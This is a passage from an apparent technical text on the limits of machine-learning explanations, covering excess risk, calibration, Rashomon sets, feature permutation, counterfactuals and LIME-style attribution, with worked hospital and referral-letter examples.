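Even if an analyst knew the excess risk, its meaning would depend on the loss. Under squared error, it is the mean squared distance to the target, as derived earlier, which limits how many predictions can be far from it. If costs are in thousands of euros and the excess risk is 0.01, at most 1% of patients can have a prediction more than 1,000 euros from the target, because a larger share would by itself push the mean squared distance above 0.01.

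Under log loss, the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted class probabilities, averaged over all records. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) lists this identity beside the one for the Brier score, whose excess is a squared distance between probabilities. The two losses rank errors differently. Under the Brier score, predicting 20% when the truth is 10% is as bad as predicting 60% when the truth is 50%. Under log loss, the divergences are 0.037 and 0.020, so the error on the rarer outcome counts for almost twice as much.

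For 0-1 loss with two classes, let p(x) be the probability of the positive class. Choosing the less likely class at x raises the chance of an error by |2p(x) − 1|, the margin between the two probabilities. Agreeing with f* adds nothing, so

R(f̂) − R(f*) = E[ |2p(X) − 1| · 1{f̂(X) ≠ f*(X)} ]

where the last factor is 1 when the classes differ and 0 otherwise. A classifier that disagrees with f* on 20% of patients, all with p = 0.51, has an excess risk of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. So does one that disagrees on 0.4% of patients whose outcome is certain. An accuracy within half a percentage point of the best possible is therefore compatible with the wrong decision rule for one patient in five. An explanation of what moves patients across the cut-off could be right about f̂ and wrong about f* for all of them.

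These identities are all averages over P, so they do not limit predictions for records that never occur. They also describe the values of f̂, not its slope.

### A ripple with a large gradient

Let X again be uniform between 0 and 1, and consider

f*(x) = x  and  f̂(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The functions are never more than 0.01 apart and look like the same line on an ordinary plot. A squared sine averages one half, so the mean squared gap is 0.01² × ½ = 0.00005. The slope of f* is 1 everywhere, but that of f̂ is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative on about 47% of the interval.

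A gradient explanation at a point where the slope is −9 is faithful to the model, because a tiny increase in x does lower the prediction at that rate. As a description of f*, it has the wrong sign and its magnitude is nine times too large. A faster ripple, 0.01·sin(1,000,000x), has the same mean squared gap, and so the same risk, but its slope reaches 10,000 in either direction. The error in the slope can therefore be arbitrarily large for any positive excess risk, however small.

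A test set is unlikely to reveal the ripple. Suppose the outcome is f*(X) plus noise e of variance 1, and write h for the gap f̂(X) − f*(X). Even if an analyst knew f* and could compare the two functions on the same cases, the difference in squared error for one case would be

(e − h)² − e² = h² − 2eh

Its mean is 0.00005 and its standard deviation is about 2 × √0.00005, or 0.014. For the mean to be two standard errors above zero, the analyst needs (2 × 0.014 / 0.00005)², or about 320,000 test cases. An analyst who knew only that the noise variance is 1, and compared the test loss with that, would need about 3.2 billion test cases if the noise is normal.

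Explanations that use larger steps are much more reliable here. Increasing x by 0.1 changes f* by 0.1 and f̂ by 0.08 to 0.12. With only one feature, the partial dependence plot is f̂ itself, so it is always within 0.01 of f*.

Real networks have something like this ripple. Many use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so puts sharp bends into the learned function. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image networks that differed only in how much these bends were rounded off. Networks with sharper bends had noisier gradients, so the noise in a gradient picture is at least partly a real property of the network.

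A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over slightly perturbed copies of the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the result describes a smoothed substitute for the network, and they measure how far it departs from the original. In the ripple example, averaging the slope over a window of width 0.1 gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2, which is wrong for the slope of f̂ at most points but nearly right for the slope of f*. It is nearly right only because f* is smooth at that scale. If f* had the ripple too, averaging would remove a real feature of it.

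### Held-out loss and calibration

The held-out loss estimates R(f̂) but not the excess risk. *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives the example of a Brier score of 0.15, which is close to optimal only if the irreducible error R(f*) is also close to 0.15.

Comparing two models that use the same record is more informative, because R(f*) cancels. If a competitor's test loss is 0.2 lower, the excess risk of f̂ is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. When no competitor does better, the analyst learns less, since all the models may have missed the same pattern.

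A calibration curve checks a model's probabilities. The analyst groups cases by predicted probability and plots the observed frequency of the outcome in each group. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Berta and colleagues set out how this relates to the risk of a classifier trained with log loss or the Brier score:

risk = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible error

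Calibration error measures how far the predictions are from the observed frequencies among patients with the same prediction. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among those patients. The excess risk is the sum of the two, but a calibration curve shows only the calibration error.

Suppose half of all patients have a true risk of 10%, the other half have a true risk of 50%, and a recorded feature distinguishes the two groups. Model A predicts 30% for everyone. Model B distinguishes the groups but overstates both risks by ten percentage points.

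| | Prediction for each half | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30%, 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 20%, 60% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Target f* | 10%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Model A has a perfect calibration curve but is further from the target than model B, which is poorly calibrated. The distinguishing feature changes the true risk by 40 points. A faithful attribution gives that feature zero in model A and the full 40 points in model B.

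Calibration error can be repaired after training. An analyst can use held-out cases to fit a function that converts the model's scores into better probabilities. Berta and colleagues show that the calibration error equals the reduction in risk from the best possible conversion, so the fall in loss after conversion can serve as an estimate of it. They prefer this to grouping predictions into bins, which gives biased estimates. But no conversion can separate patients who have the same score, so model A's grouping loss would remain.

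The two errors also reach their minima at different times in training. In an image network that Berta and colleagues tracked, the point with the lowest validation loss minimised neither error. They recommend stopping training when the loss after recalibration is lowest, then recalibrating. Large models that see their training data only once are often well calibrated already, but fine-tuning on a specific task tends to undo this.

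### Performance by subgroup

Subgroup checks can detect grouping loss by splitting the cases on something other than the prediction. In the example, splitting model A's patients by the distinguishing feature gives observed rates of 10% and 50%, while the model predicts 30% for both, so the grouping loss is at least 0.04. Splitting them by an irrelevant feature gives 30% in both halves and doesn't reveal the loss. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) likewise explains that it is possible to put a lower bound on the grouping loss but difficult to put an upper bound on it.

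The number of possible subgroups is the main obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million of them, and most will contain few patients or none. In a subgroup of 50 patients with a true rate of 30%, the observed rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a ten-point error in the model could easily go unnoticed. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level, about five will appear to show errors even when the model is perfect.

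A second model can make the search less arbitrary. Under squared error, the average residual Y − f̂(X) at record x is f*(x) − f̂(x). If a model trained on residuals from held-out data can predict the residuals of further new cases, f̂ differs from f*. The reduction in test loss from adding these predictions to f̂ estimates a lower bound on the excess risk. Failure to predict the residuals is weaker evidence that f̂ matches f*, because the second model may be unable to represent the gap; for example, a shallow decision tree would miss the ripple.

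### Estimating the irreducible error

An analyst with a good estimate of R(f*) could subtract it from the test loss to get the excess risk. The lowest test loss that any model achieves on the same record is an approximate upper bound on R(f*), but the true value could be much lower.

For language models, researchers extrapolate. They train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to the losses. Finzi and colleagues use the form

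R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is here the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the constant E is the estimate of the irreducible error. The idea is that E remains when both model and data grow without limit.

Such estimates can be sensitive to small errors. Suppose the amount of data rises tenfold at each step, model size does not affect the loss, and the losses are 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. Each improvement is half the previous one, so the losses approach 2.00 and the last model has an excess risk of 0.25. If the final loss were 2.23, the same calculation would give a limit of 1.91 and an excess risk of 0.32. If it were 2.27, they would be 2.07 and 0.20. Researchers fit many more than three points, but they still have to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest model. E also includes any error that all models in the family share and that more scale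 would not remove, so it may overstate R(f*).

Repeated outcomes for the same record allow R(f*) to be estimated without extrapolation. Half the squared difference between two independent outcomes for a record is, on average, the variance of the outcome at that record. Averaging this quantity over many such pairs drawn from P estimates R(f*) under squared error, without using any model. This is feasible when several people label the same image. *Experts Don't Cheat* uses pairs of answers to the same input to train models to detect gaps in their own knowledge. The method is much harder to apply to hospital records, because two patients rarely share a detailed record, and matching patients who are merely similar adds real differences between them to the estimate.

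Another option is to ask experts. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) notes that the distribution of true probabilities is always unknown in real applications, and cites a proposal to compare the model's scores with expert opinion about that distribution. For example, doctors might know that roughly half of these patients face a 10% risk and half a 50% risk. This comparison would expose model A, which predicts 30% for everyone, but not a model that predicts 50% for the low-risk patients and 10% for the high-risk ones, because its scores have the same distribution as the true risks. The test loss would expose this second model, whose Brier score is 0.33.

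## Finding where training leaves the function undetermined

In the ripple example, f̂ had badly wrong slopes even though its risk was only slightly higher. Two models can also have exactly the same risk and still rely on different features, make different predictions for records that never occur, or compute the same probabilities from different scores. Training returns only one of them, so an explanation of that model also describes the parts of it that neither the loss nor the data determined.

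### Many models with nearly the same risk

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the existence of many good models "Rashomon", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. In Breiman's linear regression example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30, and several of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well. Two statisticians can therefore each fit a model, find nothing wrong with it, and reach different conclusions about how nature works. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the analyst can't determine which model generated the data.

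*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures how much good models can differ in their reliance on a feature. The Rashomon set contains every candidate whose empirical risk lies within a tolerance ε of a reference model's, usually the best one. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a given feature among the models in this set. If the range for first-day blood tests starts near zero, a good cost model can rely very little on them, even if the hospital's own model gives them a large attribution. If the range starts well above zero, every good model in the class uses them.

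Listing the whole set is generally intractable, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, but it is feasible for small decision trees, even though 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, built a fast algorithm that searches for all the near-optimal trees. Where they could compare its output with a complete list, it recovered at least 98% of the list on average. On two larger problems, it found more than a million trees that were better than the best tree from an earlier approximate method. The data therefore rule out nearly all possible models but still leave more than anyone could inspect. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that near-optimal models make up around 10⁻³⁷ per cent of all possible models, even with a generous tolerance.

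For neural networks, researchers sample the set by training the same network repeatedly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance from the same data and model specification. They trained one image network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed. Accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but two of these networks disagreed on 16% of the test images on average. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 2.4 points. A larger network with more pretraining reached 86.2%, and its retrained copies still disagreed on 6% of images. A badly chosen label can't explain these differences,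 because every retrained network would share that defect.

The consequences for explanation are clearest when features can substitute for one another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative from each cluster of variants. The models did about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied much more on other participants, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A list of "important variants" from any one of these models would depend a good deal on which representatives it used.

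Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured predictions and explanations together. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying the initial weights, the order of the training cases, or dropout (the random switching-off of units). On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most half a point. For up to roughly 50% of the test images, at least two near-optimal networks predicted different classes. This percentage grows with the number of networks in the pool. Two networks that are each right on 86% of images can disagree on at most 28%, since at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree.

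To compare explanations, they took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input and counted how many top-scoring features the two attributions shared. The top features often differed. On the three tabular datasets, varying only the initial weights usually produced a smaller Rashomon set than varying only the order of the cases, but the networks in it disagreed more and shared fewer top features. An analyst therefore can't use the size of the Rashomon set to measure how unstable the explanations are.

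Choosing the model with the best validation score is not a reliable way to find the best model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined sets of models that were equally good as far as formal testing could show. Measured accuracy differed by up to 16% within a set (for a breast ultrasound network), but models that did well on the validation data often did worse on the test data, and vice versa.

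### Two features that are always equal

Suppose the hospital stores the number of first-day blood tests twice, as x₁ in the ward's system and as x₂ in the laboratory's. The two fields are equal for every patient in P. Choose units so that the average cost of a stay equals the number of tests, and consider the family of models

f_a(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

Whenever x₁ = x₂, this is a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₁ = x₁, whatever a is. Every model in the family therefore makes the same prediction for every patient who can occur, and has zero excess risk. But the prediction rises by a for each unit of x₁, so a gradient explanation gives x₁ a credit of a. The prediction is also a at the record (1, 0), which has one test in the first field and none in the second. With a = 3, the credit for x₁ is 3, the credit for x₂ is −2, and the prediction at (1, 0) is 3.

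The target function does not determine which value of a is right. Under squared error, f*(1, 0) would be the average cost of patients with that record, and there are no such patients. More data from P would not help, because the new records would also have x₁ = x₂. The credit of 3 correctly describes f̂, but it is not a fact about patients.

Exact duplicates are easy to find and delete. Near-duplicates are more common and leave almost as much freedom. Let both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let f* = x₁. Then f_a − f* = (1 − a)(x₂ − x₁), and the excess risk is

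(1 − a)² · E[(x₂ − x₁)²] = 2(1 − ρ)(1 − a)²

With ρ = 0.99, every a between 0.29 and 1.71 keeps the excess risk within 0.01. With ρ = 0.9, the range shrinks to between 0.78 and 1.22. An analyst who can't measure differences in risk smaller than 0.01 can't use the test loss to choose between values of a within the range.

### How the optimiser chooses

Training produces a particular value of a, and in simple cases one can work out why. Let the model be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the two features equal in all training cases. The loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so its gradient is the same for both weights. Each step of gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. From a start at (0, 0), training ends at (0.5, 0.5). From a start at (0.8, −0.4), it ends at (1.1, −0.1), where x₂ has a small negative credit.

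The first result follows from a general rule that when many settings of the weights in a linear model fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A penalty on squared weights likewise pushes a towards 0.5, from any starting point. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights does not, because |a| + |1 − a| equals 1 for every a between 0 and 1. A decision tree has to break the tie between the two features at each split, and may take whichever feature its code evaluates first. The attribution for x₁ could therefore be 0.5, 1.1 or 1 depending on settings that most analysts would not report.

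D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which the choice has large practical effects. A standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, a growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 days and β = 1.1 with D = 1 day. At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and about 0.4% in the second. In their simulations, the starting value of D determined the forecast. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

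### Scores that move while probabilities stay fixed

The third kind of freedom is present at every input, including the training cases. A classifier with several classes usually computes one score sₖ per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities, the predicted class and the log loss unchanged, because the factor e^(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that much work on gradient explanations nevertheless uses the score of a single class.

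For example, let s₁ = 2x and s₂ = 0. Adding −5x to both gives −3x and −5x. The slope of the first score changes from 2 to −3, but increasing x raises the probability of the first class by the same amount in both versions. A hospital model that computes a single log-odds score doesn't have this problem, because any change to that score changes the predicted probability.

If score gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks often pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also act as a rough model of what typical images of each class look like. When they trained networks to make that implicit model more accurate, the gradients became more structured and did better on tests of explanations. Making it less accurate had the opposite effect. These results support their hypothesis but do not prove that the same thing happens in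 standard training. If they are right, a sensible-looking gradient picture may show what would make the image more typical of its class rather than what separates that class from the others.

Taking gradients of the probabilities removes the ambiguity but can hide the influence of features when the model is confident. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that two models which behave identically near an input always have the same gradients after the softmax but can have different gradients before it. With two classes, the gradient of p₁ is p₁(1 − p₁) times the gradient of s₁ − s₂. At p₁ = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001, so every feature appears to have almost no influence on the prediction. The difference s₁ − s₂, which is the log-odds of one class against the other, avoids both problems because the shift cancels out and it doesn't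 flatten when the model is confident. With more classes, subtracting the average score from each score also removes the shift.

### What happens when a method permutes features

Many explanation methods change one feature and leave the others alone, so they evaluate the model on records like (1, 0). In permutation importance, the simplest case, the analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and measures how much the loss rises. Partial dependence plots and the marginal form of Shapley values also create such records. Even model class reliance uses shuffled features to measure how much a model relies on each one.

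In the equal-features example, shuffling x₁ changes the prediction by the difference between two patients' values of x₁, multiplied by a. If the features have variance 1, this raises the squared error by 2a² on average, and shuffling x₂ raises it by 2(1 − a)².

| a | Credit to x₁, x₂ | Prediction at (1, 0) | Permutation importance of x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
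| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 3, −2 | 3 | 18, 8 |

All four models are perfect. The importance scores differ because shuffling produces records with x₁ ≠ x₂, where nothing in training constrained the model.

Near-duplicate features cause the same problem. Two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation 0.99 differ by more than 0.5 in about one real record in 2,500. After the analyst shuffles one of them, they differ by that much in 72% of records. Each value is ordinary by itself, so checking the range of each column would not reveal the problem.

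Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested how much this matters on simulated data, where the right answer is known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had weight 1, and the other weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. When all features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with weight 1, and often above a feature with weight 1.2. Linear models kept the right order, so the error required both correlated features and a flexible model.

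A smaller simulation shows the mechanism in forests. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The data lay along a diagonal band, while the shuffled records filled the whole square. In the empty corners, each tree could only return an average of training cases from one end of the band or the other. In some trees, the value of x₂ determined which end, so shuffling x₂ changed the predictions and made the useless feature appear to matter. Neural networks also gave inflated importance scores, but because their predictions in the empty corners varied a lot from one training run to the next.

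Hooker and Mentch also compared two measures on data from a bicycle-sharing scheme, where a forest predicted hourly rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation, but low when they shuffled its column, trained a new forest on the shuffled data and measured the loss of accuracy. The low ranking means that the other columns, some of which carry much the same information, could replace temperature, not that cyclists ignore it.

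They add that gradients and LIME avoid extrapolation because they stay near real cases. These methods do stay near them, but even a small step can extrapolate if it goes in the wrong direction. In the equal-features example, any step in x₁ alone, however small, leaves the line on which all the data lie, and the derivative in that direction is a.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

The definition of a counterfactual doesn't require it to be close to real cases, so a search for one may end in a small region that the model assigned to the other class by accident. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same predicted class, and the model predicts that class all along the path. If a doctor receives an unjustified counterfactual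 for a patient, it places the patient in a region of the other class that contains no correctly classified training patients.

Their first test looks for such pockets around a given case:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in another class, and draw a ball around the original case that just reaches it.
2. Fill the ball with random points and keep those that the model puts in that other class.
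3. Link points that lie within a small distance of each other. Any group that includes the training case is justified.
4. For the remaining groups, extend the search outwards, one training case at a time, until each group either joins a correctly classified case or stops growing. Groups that never join one are unjustified.

In a second test, Laugel and colleagues took the cases where more than a quarter of the sampled counterfactual points were unjustified. For each case, they generated a counterfactual with a published method and used the same linking procedure to check whether it was justified. They tried three methods, HCLS, Growing Spheres and LORE. The models were random forests of 200 trees and one support vector machine.

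| Dataset and model | Cases with an unjustified pocket nearby | Justified counterfactuals in high-risk cases, by method |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 94–98% |

The first column of results counts a case even if the pocket nearby is very small, so its figures are less alarming than they look. In the recidivism data, about 27% of the sampled counterfactual points were unjustified on average, and the three methods avoided the pockets at least 94% of the time even in the high-risk cases. The iris results are worse, with up to 37% of counterfactuals unjustified. All of these datasets have few features, and filling a ball with random points becomes impractical when there are many. The experiments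 therefore show that the problem occurs, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur in a hospital model with hundreds of features.

Justification is also a fairly lenient standard. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals, because each class occupies one connected region, but a linear model's counterfactuals can still be arbitrary. Suppose the equal-features model flags a patient when f_a exceeds 0.5, and one patient's record is (0, 0). If only x₁ may change, it has to exceed 1 when a = 0.5 but only 1/6 when a = 3. Any correctly flagged patient at (1, 1) justifies both counterfactuals, which differ only because of a.

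One fix is to use the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class as the counterfactual. It is justified under the test, and it is a real person's record. However, it will usually be further from the original case than the closest possible counterfactual, and finding it requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. HCLS and LORE did somewhat better than Growing Spheres, perhaps because they don't require the closest possible point.

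### Checks before relying on an explanation

The most direct check is to retrain the model several times and compare the explanations. Apicella and colleagues advise varying each source of randomness separately, and reporting any averaged attribution with its spread across models or the share of models in which each feature ranks near the top. They would treat cases on which good models disagree as uncertain, and not give them a single unqualified explanation. The number of refits limits the conclusion. If ten refits all rank the same feature first, as many as 26% of possible refits could still rank a different one first, at 95% confidence, by the (1 − κ)ˡ formula that Chervonenkis used for error rates.

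Agreement between refits can also be misleading. A linear model trained from zero gives the two equal features half the credit each, with every random seed, although the data don't determine the split. D'Amour and colleagues describe refitting as a conservative test because it explores only some of the freedom the data leave. Changing the penalty, the scale of the starting weights and the type of model as well can reveal more of it. Where the model class allows it, a better method is to search the Rashomon set for the models that use a feature most and least. Disagreement matters more for inference than for audit, because an audit concerns only the deployed model.

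The next check is whether the artificial records used to produce an explanation resemble the training data. Most software can save these records. The analyst puts the features on a common scale, measures the distance from each artificial record to the nearest training case, and compares the results with the same distances for real held-out cases. If 95% of held-out patients lie within some distance of a training case but only 40% of the artificial ones do, most of the explanation rests on extrapolation. With many features, distances become less informative, and a classifier trained to tell artificial records from real ones is often more sensitive. If the classifier succeeds on new records, the explanation method is generating records unlike the real data. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the artificial records are realistic, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

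For models with one score per class, the analyst can do the check in a line of algebra or code by adding the same function of the input to every score and seeing whether the explanation changes. If it does, the analyst should switch to score differences. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly advise that tests that delete pixels from an image should track the probability or the accuracy, not the raw score.

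When an explanation fails the distance check, the analyst can restrict the perturbations to plausible records. Conditional permutation replaces a patient's value with one drawn from patients whose other features are similar. For the equal features, the only plausible value of x₁ is the one already there, so both features have zero importance for every a. This removes the arbitrary part of the explanation, but also any sign that the model uses blood tests. Dropping one feature and refitting also gives zero. Hooker and Mentch recommend these methods over plain permutation. They also suggest removing or shuffling correlated features together before refitting, to recover their shared importance. Conditional methods also need an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which can be wrong.

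Partial dependence plots are harder to repair. The analyst can draw a separate curve for each patient and mark the stretch where the value of x₁ is plausible given that patient's other features. Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging only the marked stretches. Different patients contribute to that average at different values of x₁, so a change that appears to come from x₁ can really be due to x₂.

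Another approach is to train the model on the kind of input that the explanation will use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model on text with randomly masked words. Replacing a word with the mask then produces a kind of input that was common in training, so the change in the model's output is no longer an extrapolation. This works only for the replacement used in training, and an analyst who receives a finished model can't add it without further training. All these checks are necessary because training leaves the function undetermined on unfamiliar inputs, which also allows someone to deliberately train a model so that its explanations look harmless while its ordinary predictions stay the same.

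## Checking that an explanation describes the learned function

An explanation can misdescribe f̂ even when nobody has tampered with the model. Most explanation methods approximate f̂ near one case with a function g that is simple enough to read. They fit g to the outputs of f̂, which, unlike the outcomes used in training, contain no noise and are available in any quantity. As in training, the resulting function depends on the loss, the candidate functions and the cases used for the fit.

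### LIME as empirical risk minimisation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for any model that an analyst can run. Suppose a model reads referral letters and predicts the probability that a patient will need intensive care. It starts at 0.1, adds 0.6 if the letter contains "sepsis" or "septic" or both, and adds 0.2 if the letter contains "urgent". One patient's letter contains all three words, so the prediction is 0.9. LIME explains it as follows:

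1. Describe the letter by its readable parts, here a list of ones and zeros for which words are present.
2. Make altered copies by deleting words at random. The number of deleted words is also random.
3. Run the model on each copy z and record the output f̂(z).
4. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original letter and σ is a width that the analyst sets.
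5. Select at most K words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

The last step minimises

Σ π(z) · (f̂(z) − g(z))²

which is a weighted empirical risk. The altered copies are the sample, the model's outputs take the place of the outcomes, and the candidates are linear functions of at most K words. The three sources of excess risk also carry over. A linear function may be unable to match f̂, there may be too few copies, and the lasso is only a fast substitute for trying every set of K words. Extra copies are usually cheap. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies.

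With three words there are only eight possible copies, so the analyst can run the model on all of them. If D² is the number of deleted words, the fit has an exact solution. The coefficient of "urgent" is 0.2 for any σ, and the coefficients of "sepsis" and "septic" are both 0.6·q/(1 + q), where q = e^(−1/σ²).

| Width σ | "sepsis" | "septic" | "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
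| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

When σ is small, the fit depends mostly on copies with one missing word. Deleting "sepsis" alone doesn't change the prediction, because "septic" is still there. A larger σ also gives weight to copies that lack both words, and the prediction drops sharply for those copies. Each row solves its own fitting problem exactly, but a doctor who saw only the top row would conclude that the model ignores sepsis.

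### Eight methods, one fitting problem

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear function to f̂ around a case. They differ in how they perturb the case and in whether they match the linear function to the outputs of f̂ or to its slopes.

| Method | Perturbed inputs | Quantity matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random noise added | Slopes |
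| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Random noise added | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | All features multiplied by one random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The same, with factors close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Changes in output |

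SmoothGrad is an example of the correspondence. Suppose the linear function's slope vector w is chosen to minimise the average squared distance between w and the gradient of f̂ at the noisy inputs. The mean minimises average squared distance, so the best w is the average gradient, which is the definition of SmoothGrad. For the referral letter, Occlusion gives the three words scores of 0, 0 and 0.2, and KernelSHAP gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. LIME's scores move from one set to the other as σ grows.

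Some methods don't fit this description. Han and colleagues exclude methods whose attributions can be independent of the model, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which highlight parts of an image. Other methods, such as DeepLIFT, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

Han and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement. If f̂ is simple enough to belong to G, the method should return f̂. For f̂(x) = 2x at x = 5, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 2, while the other five return 10, the slope multiplied by the input. Han and colleagues found the same split when explaining a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 country statistics. They therefore recommend noise-adding methods for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for features that are either present or absent. The results differ partly because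 they are in different units, since 10 is the amount by which the prediction exceeds its value at x = 0. But a reader who takes the 10 for a slope will be wrong by a factor of five.

### A line fitted to a curve

The choice of neighbourhood can change the sign of a slope. Suppose a hospital's model predicts cost from age alone. With x as the number of decades above age 50, the prediction in thousands of euros is

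f̂(x) = 10 − 1.5x + 0.5x³

Predicted cost rises overall from 1,000 euros at age 20 to 19,000 at age 80, but falls by 2,000 between 40 and 60. An analyst fits a line by least squares to the predictions for ages spread evenly within h decades of 50. Let x = (age − 50)/10 and let f̂(x) be the predicted cost in thousands of euros. The line's slope is the average of x·f̂(x) divided by the average of x², which equals −1.5 + 0.3h² thousand euros per decade.

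| Ages used | Slope, euros per decade | Root mean squared error on those ages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 only (the gradient) | −1,500 | |
| 45 to 55 | −1,425 | €9 |
| 20 to 80 | +1,200 | €2,041 |

The slope becomes positive once the neighbourhood extends more than about 22 years on each side. Each line is the best fit for its own age range. "Age lowers the predicted cost" and "age raises the predicted cost" are both fair descriptions of this model for a 50-year-old, as long as each is stated with its age range.

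Han and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem. Each g in G has a largest error over all inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest errors. However accurate an explanation g of a case is in its own neighbourhood, the case has another neighbourhood in which g's largest error is at least d. In the proof, this other neighbourhood is the line segment from the case to the input where g's error is largest. In the age example, every line is wrong by at least 3,375 euros at some age between 20 and 80. The line fitted to ages 45 to 55 is wrong by 13,275 euros at age 80.

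The theorem's bad neighbourhood may be one that no reader cares about, so the theorem is a weak objection to an explanation with a stated range. It does rule out a single best explanation for all purposes. Narrowing the range can improve the fit, and Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, point out that more complex functions need smaller neighbourhoods for a linear fit. But some methods fit g to real cases instead of freshly generated ones, and a small neighbourhood may then contain so few cases that the explanation overfits.

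### What an explanation rules out

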